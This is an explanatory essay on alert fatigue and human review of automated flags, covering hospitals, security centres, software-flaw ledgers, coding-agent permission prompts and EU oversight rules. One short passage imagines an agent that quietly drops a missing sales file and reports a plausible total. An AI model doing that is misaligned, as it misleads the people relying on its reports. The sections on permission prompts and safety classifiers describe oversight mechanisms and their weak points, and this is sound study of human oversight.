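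NASA scientists who worked on the measurements, including Richard McPeters and Pawan Bhartia, have given a different account. The software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units (the usual unit for ozone overhead) because nobody expected real values that low, but it did not delete them. In 1984, the team noticed a surge of flags over Antarctica in the October 1983 data and compared the readings with those from a ground instrument at the South Pole. That instrument had reported about 300 units, which suggested that the satellite was wrong.

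The mistake turned out to be in the ground readings. By the time the British paper appeared, the NASA team had concluded that the low values were real and had submitted a summary for a conference that August. The flags had slowed the scientists down but had also shown them which readings to examine. Because the software had kept the flagged readings, NASA could use them to map the hole across the continent.

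## What do reviewers do with a queue of flags from an AI system?

NASA's scientists had time to investigate the flagged ozone readings, but many reviewers get far more flags than they can open. They have to choose where to start and when to stop.

*An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes how reviewers handled flags from an AI system at Delphi, a Carnegie Mellon University research group that collects figures on infections, hospital admissions and deaths. Delphi monitors up to 5 million data points a day with three reviewers. A strange figure may be the first sign of an outbreak or a reporting error. Errors matter because forecasting models use the data. In one example, false spikes in the case counts produced similar spikes in several forecasts.

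### Why Delphi's reviewers gave up on alerts

Delphi first tried a common method. Software compared each figure with recent figures from the same series and issued an alert if the difference exceeded a set number of standard deviations, a measure of how much the figures usually vary. This produced tens of thousands of alerts a day.

A threshold that sounds strict can still produce more alerts than reviewers can check carefully. If the figures follow a bell curve, about 0.27% of them lie more than three standard deviations from the average. With 5 million figures a day, reviewers would get 13,500 alerts even when nothing unusual had happened. Three people working eight hours each would have about six seconds for each alert.

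A higher threshold would have reduced the number of alerts, but the right threshold changed with the volume and quality of the data, and nobody could keep adjusting it for millions of series. The team also tried grouping alerts, but this hid some important ones. For example, deaths rise later than cases, so an alert that combines the two may join unrelated events.

The reviewers also lost interest because they couldn't tell whether the alerts they opened were dull because the day was calm or because someone had set the thresholds badly. They couldn't tell from one alert whether the next would be more important, either. Nobody required them to spend a fixed amount of time on the system, and they abandoned the alerts.

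The reviewers went back to looking through charts by hand, guided by intuition and what they had heard on the news. They found one or two events a session. They missed events in smaller regions and in indicators that the screen didn't show first, as the data's users had feared.

### Ranking instead of a threshold

The replacement scores each figure by how far it is from the software's prediction and lists the data series with the highest scores first. Reviewers start at the top and stop when the rows no longer seem worth checking.

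Ranking changes which flags a reviewer misses when she stops early, though the queue stays the same length. Suppose 20 of a day's 10,000 flags matter and she has time for 100. If the flags are in random order, she will find 0.2 important ones a day on average, or one every five days. If a ranking puts 15 of the 20 among the first 100, she will find 15 that day.

This depends on the score reflecting importance. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, tested a similar idea on the records of 4,486 heart-surgery patients. They trained models on older cases to estimate how likely doctors were to make a particular decision, such as giving the blood thinner heparin, for a patient in a given condition. They then scored the decisions in later cases:

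anomaly score = 1 − probability of the decision, given the patient's condition

If doctors give heparin to 97% of similar patients, withholding it scores 0.97 and giving it scores 0.03. The software scored each decision against the patient's condition beforehand and again a day later. It used the lower score, so a decision triggered an alert only if it remained unusual.

A panel of 15 critical-care specialists then assessed 222 alerts. They judged between 25% and 66% of the alerts to be true, depending on the kind of decision and how unusual it was. The rate was highest for the strongest outliers, which supports putting those first, though a third of them were still not useful. The patients' own doctors never saw the alerts, so the study did not measure how they would have responded.

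Delphi's reviewers also needed context, because they couldn't tell from a score alone whether it reflected an outbreak or a change in how hospitals count admissions. Each row in the new system has a chart and a map, and reviewers can compare a county with its neighbours, its state and the country. They then record the type of event, its severity, and whether the flagged figure was its source, and they can link several events. One reviewer noted that counties in Puerto Rico were having repeated spikes of respiratory illness that month. Reviewers had recorded no such patterns when they inspected the charts by hand.

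### How much of the improvement came from ranking?

With the new system, reviewers recorded up to 49 events in a session and 54 times as many events per minute as with manual inspection.

Joshi and colleagues had also run a bare version for 30 weeks, which showed charts of the top-ranked series and little else. The full system was about five times as fast as the bare version. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the bare version was already about 11 times as fast as manual inspection, and that the interface and the reviewers' growing experience accounted for the rest of the speedup. The split is rough, because reviewers did not use the bare version to document events for Delphi's users.

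The 54-fold gain is over the manual inspection that reviewers turned to after giving up on alerts, although the abstract calls it an improvement on "traditional alert-based methods". The manual inspection was already failing, and some of the gain came from better record-keeping. One reviewer recalled spending much of the old sessions scrolling, sorting and documenting. Nobody has compared the ranked list with a well-tuned set of alerts that reviewers still used.

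The evaluation lasted three months and involved three reviewers, two of whom belonged to the core team that built the system. The team added filters, an overview map and a history of each score one after another, so the team can't separate the effect of each addition from the effects of practice or changes in the data.

A reviewer can also record many events but miss the important ones, though there is some evidence that this did not happen in the study. Reviewers spent longer on each row as the team added features, so they were not rushing. With the added features, they later corrected none of their entries, compared with at least three over a similar period without them. When someone rechecked the linked events, they matched notable public-health events. But the study did not count the important events in the part of the list that reviewers never reached.

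Perhaps the most persuasive result is that the reviewers chose to keep using the system after the study, when they were equally free to keep using the alerts.

### Security alerts that nobody opens

Companies and governments run security operations centres, where analysts review alerts about possible attacks on computer networks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) surveys 87 studies of AI tools meant to help these analysts. Only nine of the studies have evidence from live operations or real alert data, and four of those nine share authors with the survey.

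The survey defines an "uninvestigated rate", the share of alerts on which no analyst makes a decision, but gives no measured rate for any centre. It is therefore unclear how many security alerts go unopened, or whether AI has changed that number.

Analysts probably have to examine many alerts to find one real attack, because real attacks are so rare among the alerts. One security centre could connect only about 0.01% of its daily alerts to an attack. At five minutes each, an analyst can examine 96 alerts in an eight-hour shift. If she picked them at random, she would find one connected to an attack about once every 100 shifts.

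According to Ndichu and colleagues, overloaded analysts write broad rules that suppress whole classes of alert, skim the queue by severity, and rely heavily on the severity scores their tools provide. An attacker who triggers only low-severity alerts may go unnoticed as a result.

AI can help by grouping alerts. A system called DeepCASE clusters alerts that were preceded by similar events, so an analyst judges each cluster once instead of judging every alert in it. In a test that included real company data, this cut the workload by about 90%. But an analyst who used to get through 1% of the queue would still get through only about 10% of the shorter one.

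Other systems remove alerts that are probably harmless before an analyst sees them. This lowers the measured uninvestigated rate, because suppressed alerts leave the queue without anyone looking at them. According to the survey, such a filter is usually allowed to suppress less than 2% of real threats. Someone has to examine a sample of the removed alerts to check that the filter stays within this limit.

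Chatbots mostly help with alerts that an analyst has already opened. In one organisation, 45 analysts sent 3,090 questions to OpenAI's GPT-4 over ten months, about seven a month each. They asked it mainly to explain commands and edit text, and seldom relied on it for important decisions. In a randomised trial by Microsoft, 149 novices worked about 26% faster and were 7% more accurate with the company's own assistant. The participants in that trial knew whether they had the assistant. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

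Even a large gain in speed can disappear once the analyst has to check the assistant's work. Ndichu and colleagues propose a simple measure:

net investigation velocity = time without AI ÷ (waiting + checking + switching tools + remaining work)

Suppose an analyst takes 10 minutes to examine an alert by hand. With an assistant, she waits one minute for its answer, checks the answer for four, spends one switching between tools and spends two on the remaining work. The total is eight minutes, so the velocity is 10/8, or 1.25, and she can examine 60 alerts in an eight-hour shift instead of 48. If checking takes seven minutes instead of four, the total is 11 minutes and using the assistant slows her down.

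### AI-found software flaws

After a reviewer decides that a software flaw needs fixing, someone has to write and test a repair. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing to find security flaws with its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Companies in the project search their own software. Anthropic also searches open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, and lists some of its findings in a public ledger.

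Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck has repeatedly checked that ledger. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives his count of the findings as of 2 November:

| Status | Findings |
|---|---|
| Not in the ledger | 30,617 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Reported, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
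| Marked fixed | 217 |

Only 4% of the 5,083 valid flaws that had reached maintainers were marked fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts nearly 12,000 new findings since September but only 15 more fixes.

Maintainers may have fixed some of the other 96%, because the ledger can lag well behind the repairs. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 fixes in the ledger when Anthropic's own dashboard listed 421 patched flaws. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, both times in bulk. Garrity treats the mismatch as a reason to doubt Anthropic's figures in general, but whichever number is right, a missing "fixed" label is poor evidence that nobody has fixed the flaw.

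Secrecy causes some of the delay. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026), people who find a flaw usually keep it private for 90 days or until a patch is available, so that attackers can't exploit it first. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* adds that some patches never get a public notice.

As Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, the ledger also omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and patch in their own software. This may be the project's most productive part. Anthropic reported that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company in the project, contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Such companies have paid staff who know the code and are responsible for it. The Facebook programmers who fixed errors during code review, but not from an overnight list, had the same advantage.

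Some reports go unfixed because a maintainer has read them and found nothing to fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. By early November he had examined 34 and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity. A report that a maintainer has carefully reviewed and rejected can look neglected in the ledger until Anthropic withdraws the finding.

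There is good evidence that people can't keep up with the flags. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly, and the company has a backlog of its own. On 8 October it said it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000, and that the bottleneck was how many its staff could validate. Most of the unread queue was therefore still at Anthropic and had not reached maintainers. The company has since released a scanner that lets maintainers request a search and sort through the results themselves, which moves some of the review work to them.

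Maintainers can't rely on Claude's severity labels to decide what to read first. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. If a maintainer has 40 reports and time for 10, about 37 of them will carry one of the top two ratings, so the labels will hardly help in choosing which 10 to read.

### A gun alert that reviewers had cancelled

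Reviewers need to sort flags quickly and correctly, and the result also needs to reach everyone who saw the flag. Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use Omnilert, a system that searches security-camera images for guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, it issued an alert about Taki Allen, a student sitting outside Kenwood High School who had a bag of Doritos and no gun.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. Within two minutes, two of the school system's safety staff and a police official had reviewed the image and cancelled the alert. At 7:17, the school's principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local station because it was after hours. Police arrived at 7:23 and drew their guns on Allen.

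The principal did not see at first that staff had cancelled the alert. The principal opened a link in a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image, according to a report by Maryland's inspector general for education quoted in the Baltimore Banner. On a phone, zooming in on the student's hand could cause a user to miss the cancellation message. The principal also tried to reach the safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the school grounds.

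The cancellation was a low-salience alert, easier to miss than a picture of what might have been a gun. The principal had good reason to focus on the picture. Staff had received thousands of Omnilert alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% had required a call to the police, but ignoring a real gun is so dangerous that a principal who sees only the alert could reasonably call anyway.

The principal also did not need to decide anything. Under the school system's procedure, trained safety staff validate or cancel each alert and contact the police if necessary, while principals and others receive notifications "for awareness purposes". But some people who receive an alert for awareness will act on it. This message appeared to show an emergency, and the inspector general could not confirm that principals had received the training the school system described, because there were no attendance records.

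Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. At the Veterans Affairs hospital, patients were more likely to go without follow-up when two clinicians received the same alert about a scan. Kenwood had the opposite problem, because an extra recipient acted after the reviewers had finished. The inspector general recommended that the school system reconsider how many people get the alerts, and that staff view them in Omnilert's app, where everyone would see the same format.

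### Permission prompts in coding agents

Some AI systems raise flags about their own actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes and runs software on a programmer's computer. For most of its history, it paused by default to ask for approval before running a command or changing a file. Programmers can't miss these prompts the way clinicians missed the quiet line at Vanderbilt, because the prompts interrupt their work.

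Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the prompts. That rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because a programmer who checked every command without error would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were safe.

To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. The testers rejected it in 143 sessions (13.6%). They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts.

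The decline resembles the one among doctors in Singapore, who dismissed a repeated reminder about urinary catheters faster and faster. It is harder to argue that the testers had thought it through and made up their minds, because the dangerous command was new to them. But they may have been less careful than programmers at work, since they were in a test environment and had no files of their own to lose.

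Anthropic ran the study to compare people with a classifier, a model that checks each action and blocks the risky ones. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%). The testers approved 800 of those 937, and they stopped only six of the commands the classifier let through. Neither stopped the other 110.

The comparison doesn't measure how often the classifier blocks harmless commands, so a rule that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because programmers get more done when they don't have to approve each step. But more than 86% of the testers approved an action they should have rejected after a moment's reading, and that finding doesn't depend on how good the classifier is.

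Outside the study, many users had turned off some or all of the prompts, much as a nurse might turn down a monitor's alarm. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts, and about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves certain commands automatically.

In August 2026, Anthropic began making the classifier the default for new sessions on most of its plans. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking for approval of each action. Users should therefore see far fewer prompts, with a larger share that deserve attention. Anthropic does not report whether users read them more carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

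The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual requests. The gap doesn't measure how much more carefully they review plans, since they may reject a plan only because they want something done differently. Still, plans come up less often than commands, and users have opinions about how to do the tasks they set. A single command in the middle of a long job may mean little to someone who hasn't followed the earlier steps.

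### Problems that an agent does not report

A reviewer can only respond to a problem if the system reports it. Suppose a manager asks an agent to add up sales from four regional files, and one file is missing. If the agent adds up the other three and reports the total without mentioning the missing file, the manager has no flag to review, and the total may look plausible. She would have to check the inputs herself to find the problem, even though she had delegated that work to the agent.

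## Which designs get quiet alerts acted on?

If an agent doesn't report a missing file, the manager has no alert to respond to. Even when it does, its designers have to choose when the alert arrives, who gets it, how forceful it is and what happens if nobody responds.

Most research on these choices concerns pop-ups in hospitals. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found randomised trials supporting interruptive alerts but none of passive alerts, although all of its studies of passive alerts reported good results. The Vanderbilt trial randomised a quiet alert, and clinicians seldom acted on it. Designers of quiet alerts therefore often have to borrow from what has worked for pop-ups.

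### Timing

A clinician who sees a reminder while ordering blood tests can easily add one more test. If the reminder appears ten minutes earlier, she has to remember it or interrupt what she is doing.

*Right Idea, Wrong Time* (2025) describes how a large US health system redesigned three pop-ups. One recommended HIV screening, and the redesign moved it to when a clinician orders laboratory tests. It then appeared 87% less often, but screening orders rose from 3,561 to 4,547 a month. Orders per alert rose about tenfold, though clinicians also order some of these tests without a prompt.

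The other two changes only removed unnecessary repeats. A four-hour lockout on an administrative alert cut its appearances by 86%, and staff complied as often as before. An alert about discrepancies in a child's head measurement stopped appearing during video appointments, when nobody can measure the child's head. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* suggests a similar limit of two or three appearances per visit for reminders that clinicians postpone.

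These were before-and-after comparisons in one organisation, so something else may have increased HIV testing. But Facebook's programmers also responded far more to error reports that arrived during code review. Those reports did not block their work, so good timing probably helps quiet alerts too.

However, some cases no longer trigger an alert under this design. If a clinician orders no laboratory tests, the HIV reminder does not appear, and that patient may be among the least likely to have been tested for HIV. The hospital can check for this by counting eligible patients who leave without an HIV test.

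### Severity tiers

Designers can reserve the most forceful display for the most dangerous problems, so that people can tell how urgent an alert is before they read it. In *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates*, Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009) compared two academic medical centres that used the same service to check for dangerous drug combinations. Only one centre varied the display according to severity. Across 71,350 alerts at the two centres, clinicians complied with 29% at the centre that varied the display and 10% at the other.

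Clinicians complied with 100% of the most severe alerts at the tiered hospital and 34% at the other, but the tiered hospital blocked those orders, so its clinicians had to comply. The moderately severe alerts are better evidence for tiers because clinicians could override them at both hospitals. Clinicians complied with 29% of these at the tiered hospital and 10% at the other. The hospitals may have differed in other ways that affected compliance, since Paterno and colleagues did not assign the displays at random.

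Severity tiers lose their value when too many alerts reach the top one. At a teaching hospital described in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts that the software classed as "very severe". Half of the alerts concerned one combination of blood thinners. The software checked too wide a time window, so some of those patients had presumably just switched from one drug to the other. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes another study in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than other alerts.

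Sorting alerts well takes continuing work. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* reports that experts favour tiered alerts, but that the literature has no agreed number of tiers. Companies that sell drug interaction lists don't know the individual patient, so they grade each drug combination for a generic patient. So a hospital has to regrade the alerts for its own patients and keep demoting those that prove unimportant.

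### Hard stops

*Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) defines a hard stop as an alert that either blocks an action or allows it only with a third party's override. A hard stop works even on people who don't read it, like the browser warnings that kept confused users off fake websites.

Strom and colleagues, whose trial of an alert requiring a response found no advantage over a passive one, also tested a nearly hard stop against prescribing warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can dangerously strengthen warfarin's effect. They randomised 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals. In the nearly hard stop group, 57.2% of 194 alerts were followed by no reorder of the drug within 10 minutes, compared with 13.5% of 148 in the control group. Some clinicians may have ordered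 it later.

The university's review board ended the trial after six months because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. According to Penn Medicine, none of the four came to harm.

If clinicians who received the nearly hard stop would otherwise have behaved like the control group, the alert prevented about 85 orders, or about 21 for each of the four patients whose treatment it delayed. Whether the benefit outweighed the harm depends on how many of those 85 patients would have bled and how ill the four became while they waited. The trial was too small to show either.

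People also find ways around hard stops. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* summarises cases from the review by Powers and colleagues. When one hospital required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy in a template, some stopped using the template. In another study, the researchers suspected that staff were entering false values to avoid the block. Hard stops outperformed softer alerts in three of the four studies that compared them, but none of the four compared how often patients came to harm.

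There is good evidence that hard stops change what people do, but much less that they benefit patients. Hard stops suit actions that are almost always wrong and can safely wait, if someone who can lift the block is available at any hour.

### A separate reviewer

An organisation can send an alert to someone whose job is to answer it, rather than try to get a busy nurse's attention. Kaiser Permanente, which runs 21 hospitals in northern California, does this with a model that predicts which ward patients are about to deteriorate.

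Every hour, the model estimates each patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within the next 12 hours. If the risk reaches 8%, an alert goes to a specially trained nurse who works remotely. That nurse reviews the patient's record and contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and calls the doctor. The remote nurse then monitors whether staff follow the agreed procedure. Ward staff don't see the alert. At two pilot hospitals, Kaiser had shown the scores to clinicians on a dashboard, but it hid them when it introduced the remote nurses.

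*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) studied the other 19 hospitals as they joined the programme one after another. It compared patients who triggered an alert with earlier patients who would have triggered one if the system had been running. Within 30 days, 15.8% of the first group and 20.4% of the second died. After adjustment for severity of illness and other differences between the groups, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme.

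The team did not randomise patients, and it found no clear change in treatment that could explain the lower death rate. It could not rule out a broad change in the hospitals' culture, but a general improvement in care is a less likely explanation because the risk of death among patients who triggered no alert was only 3% lower, which could be due to chance. Better training in treating deteriorating patients could still have produced the pattern, because it would mostly help those who triggered alerts.

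Other studies are less encouraging. Escobar and colleagues cite a smaller randomised trial by Kollef and colleagues in which deterioration alerts shortened hospital stays but did not reduce deaths or intensive-care admissions. They also cite a study by Bedoya and colleagues in which ward nurses largely ignored an automated score sent to them.

After two hospitals began sending warnings straight to a rapid-response team, deaths fell at one and resuscitations fell at the other. In Subbe, Duller and Bellomo's *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (2017), deaths at a British hospital fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263. In *Tele-Rapid Response Team (Tele-RRT)*, Balshi, Al-Odat and colleagues (2022) report that resuscitations fell from 3.8 to 2.3 per 1,000 inpatient days. Both were before-and-after studies. In *The Usability of Continuous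 Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems*, a review of ward monitoring, five of the 12 studies that measured mortality found better survival and seven found no significant change.

The main cost is staff. Kaiser's rapid-response nurses are on duty around the clock and have no regular patients. Its model produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients, so a hospital with 210 patients would have about six a day, too few to keep a remote nurse busy. Kaiser can spread the cost over 21 hospitals, but Escobar and colleagues doubt that many others could afford this.

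Some hospitals use a less labor-intensive version, in which a second person checks only overridden alerts. Pharmacists did this at the teaching hospital where prescribers overrode most of the "very severe" alerts. They recommended a change in 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations. The pharmacists reviewed about 40 overrides for each accepted change.

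### Messages that state the remedy

An alert that names only the fault leaves the reader to work out how to fix it. Sowan, Staggers and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, watched 30 intensive-care nurses use the type of monitor they worked with every day. Only 15 could resolve a false heart-signal alarm, and just six could trace another alarm to its source by checking that a portable monitor was properly synchronised with the bedside monitor.

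Each step through the monitor's menus took about six seconds, so even nurses who knew the answer lost time. A message such as "reconnect the portable monitor" would spare them the search. Sowan and colleagues showed the need for a remedy but did not test messages like this. The blood pressure trial, in which doctors saw a suitable drug already ticked, is better evidence that stating a remedy works, but its alert also made them aware of a problem they might have missed.

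A suggested fix can be wrong, and people in a hurry may accept it without thinking, as some doctors in that trial seem to have done. A system that can't identify the cause of a fault should suggest a check rather than a fix.

### Escalation when nobody responds

Escalation passes an unanswered alert to someone else after a set time, as UMass Memorial's paging system did with low-battery warnings. Alerting a second person adds little if both people ignore the alert for the same reason, a limit that also applied to the beeps and hallway signs at Massachusetts General.

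When alerts are escalated often, the second person also learns that most of them can wait. A team leader who receives 30 unanswered alerts a day may start to ignore them, as the staff did.

The escalation timer should stop only when someone fixes the problem, because people can acknowledge an alert and do nothing more, as happened on the *Marco Polo*. Kaiser's remote nurses do something similar to escalation when they monitor what happens after their call. No study has separated that step from the rest of the programme, so the case for escalation rests on accidents and common sense.

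### Safe behaviour when data are invalid

The receiving system can also check data-quality tags itself, so that safety does not depend on someone reading them. The NTSB recommended this after the *Royal Majesty* ran aground.

Someone still has to decide what the system should do instead. An autopilot that stops steering because its data are invalid creates a new danger unless an officer takes over, so it also needs a loud alarm. Stopping isn't always safe either. The train hit in the Washington Metro collision had stopped because it received no speed command.

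The evidence for safe defaults comes from engineering and accident investigations, not trials. Their main advantage is that engineers can test them before anyone depends on them, by feeding the system invalid data and recording what it does. Their drawback is that every false "invalid" tag interrupts something that was working.

### Testing the review process

An organisation can find out whether reviewers notice problems by planting some. Many airports use threat image projection, which adds a stored image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener spots it. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

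Screeners at the airport in the study found 88% of the planted threats. But when 51 of them examined a sample of the images, they judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems were much less common when the threat was in a bag (8%) than among loose items in a tray (65%). If screeners can recognise a test, their hit rate overstates how well they would detect a real weapon.

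Planted cases can also improve performance. People miss more targets when targets are rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Students looked for a letter T among Ls, and the T was present in 10% of ordinary trials. When the team added trials that always contained a T and gave feedback on them, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials.

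In a later experiment, students searched for two different letters, and the planted trials mainly helped them find the letter that appeared more often in those trials. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at items resembling the planted target but did not inspect more items overall. An organisation that plants only one kind of fault may therefore help its reviewers find that kind but not others.

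Estimating a reviewer's hit rate reliably takes many planted cases. If she catches 18 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for her true rate is about 68% to 99%. If she catches 180 of 200, it is about 85% to 94%.

An organisation can use planted cases to test what reviewers are able to do, and action rates to measure what they do with real alerts. It should calculate action rates separately for each type of alert, because a high rate for a common type can hide a very low one for a rare type. It also has to check what each response means. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) report in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. But in 60% of those overrides, the doctors gave as their reason that they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose as recommended. Some may have chosen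 that reason only to close the alert.

Response rates can overstate how often people act on alerts. Patient Safety Solutions describes reminders to stop unsuitable drugs. The response rate was 37.1% in geriatric clinics and 13.4% in primary care, but only 1.2% of the reminders led a doctor to stop the drug.

A low action rate can also be correct. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one alert in 11 justified action before the patient's next regular visit. A doctor who acted on 9% of those alerts could have chosen exactly the right ones or the wrong ones, so someone has to review a sample of the cases to find out.

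Neither method reveals problems that the system did not flag. Kaiser's model catches 49% of deteriorations at its alert threshold, so about half get no alert. To estimate how much a system misses, auditors have to examine a random sample of unflagged cases, most of which will be fine. The work is tedious, and even if auditors find no faults in 300 cases, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 1%.

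### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too much), override the system's output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

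These duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses, including decisions about eligibility for public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. A system already in use before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but one meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design stays the same.

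The Act does not require evidence that reviewers act on alerts. A company has to test its system and monitor it after sale, and could measure action rates as part of that work, but no article requires this measurement or sets a minimum rate. The technical standards that will explain how to comply may require more, but they are late, which was one of the European Union's reasons for the postponement.

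The medical alarm standard, IEC 60601-1-8, requires manufacturers to rank each alarm by how serious the harm could be and how soon it could happen. It prescribes colours and flashing rates for each priority, and sound patterns for audible alarms. Every alarm needs a visual signal, but it needs a sound only if the manufacturer decides in its risk assessment that one is necessary, so a silent alarm can comply.

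Manufacturers also have to test medical equipment with typical users before they sell it. These tests can show whether people notice and understand an alarm in a test room, but the standard does not require anyone to measure what happens on a ward. Sowan and colleagues note that safer alarm systems have been a national goal of the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals in the United States, since 2014.

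The EU's rules for airport screeners go further than the AI Act or the alarm standard, because they set a minimum hit rate and specify what happens to screeners who fall below it.

### A worked example: missing income data in benefit claims

Suppose a benefits agency receives 2,000 claims and renewals a day, and an AI system that screens them finds 40 with no income figure. Sorting the 40 by what could go wrong if nobody looked at them would be better than the simplest design, which puts an amber icon on them all. The numbers below are invented, and each agency would have to set its own.

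| Kind of record | Per day | Response | Owner | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system is about to cut or stop a payment | 5 | Block the cut | Senior caseworker | One cut made without an income figure |
| A caseworker is deciding the claim now | 8 | Interrupt | That caseworker | Over 10% still without a figure after two working days |
| A new claim is waiting for a decision | 18 | Queue | Named intake clerk | More than 90 records waiting |
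| The benefit does not depend on income | 9 | Log | Data manager | Any record in a monthly sample where income did matter |

The block prevents a cut while the old payment continues. If the software treats a blank as zero income, it may pay too much, and if it treats a blank as a refusal to cooperate, it may leave a family without rent money. The agency can usually recover an overpayment later, but it can't undo an eviction, so continuing the old payment is the safer default. It continues for one payment period at most. By then, the senior caseworker has to obtain the missing figure or make a decision and record the reason.

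When a caseworker opens the income page for one of the eight claims she is deciding, a pop-up reads "No income figure for October. Ask for a payslip or bank statement." She can choose "waiting for claimant" and continue with other work. Without that option, some caseworkers would type a zero to get past the message, as hospital staff may have done with hard stops. The agency should watch for a sudden rise in zeros.

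The 18 waiting claims go to one intake clerk, with a named deputy for days off. The system texts each claimant to ask for the missing figure and ranks the queue by payment due date. A record that still has no figure after three working days goes to the team leader, even if someone has opened it.

The limit of 90 comes from a simple rule for a steady queue:

records waiting = new records per day × average days each one waits

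When 18 records arrive each day and the clerk clears as many, a queue of 90 means an average wait of five working days. The limit also helps detect a gradual slowdown. If the clerk clears only 15 a day, an empty queue grows to 90 in 30 working days, even though she looks busy throughout.

Nobody needs to read the nine logged records each day. The data manager checks a sample every month in case a rule change has made income affect one of those benefits.

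If each blocked record takes 20 minutes, each interruption 5 and each queued record 10, the work takes 5 hours and 20 minutes a day. An agency should check that it can spare that much time before it switches the system on.

Someone should also watch the daily total, which will nearly always fall between about 20 and 60 if the missing figures are unrelated to one another. A jump to 400 probably means a feed of payroll data has failed. The agency should then send one alarm to the engineer responsible for the feed and hold the affected decisions, instead of adding 360 records to the queues. A fall to zero is just as suspicious, because the detector may have stopped working.

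To test the reviewers, the agency could plant two fake claims a week with missing income and remove them before any money goes out. After a year it would have about 100 results, enough to roughly estimate the hit rate of the whole team but not of each person. Some of the fakes should contain an outdated income figure instead of a blank, so that reviewers don't learn to look only for blanks.

The agency also needs to audit some of the 1,960 claims a day that the system does not flag. If auditors check 300 and find no missing or wrong income figures, the system could still be overlooking up to about 20 a day, half as many as it finds. If they check 1,500 and find none, that limit falls to about four.
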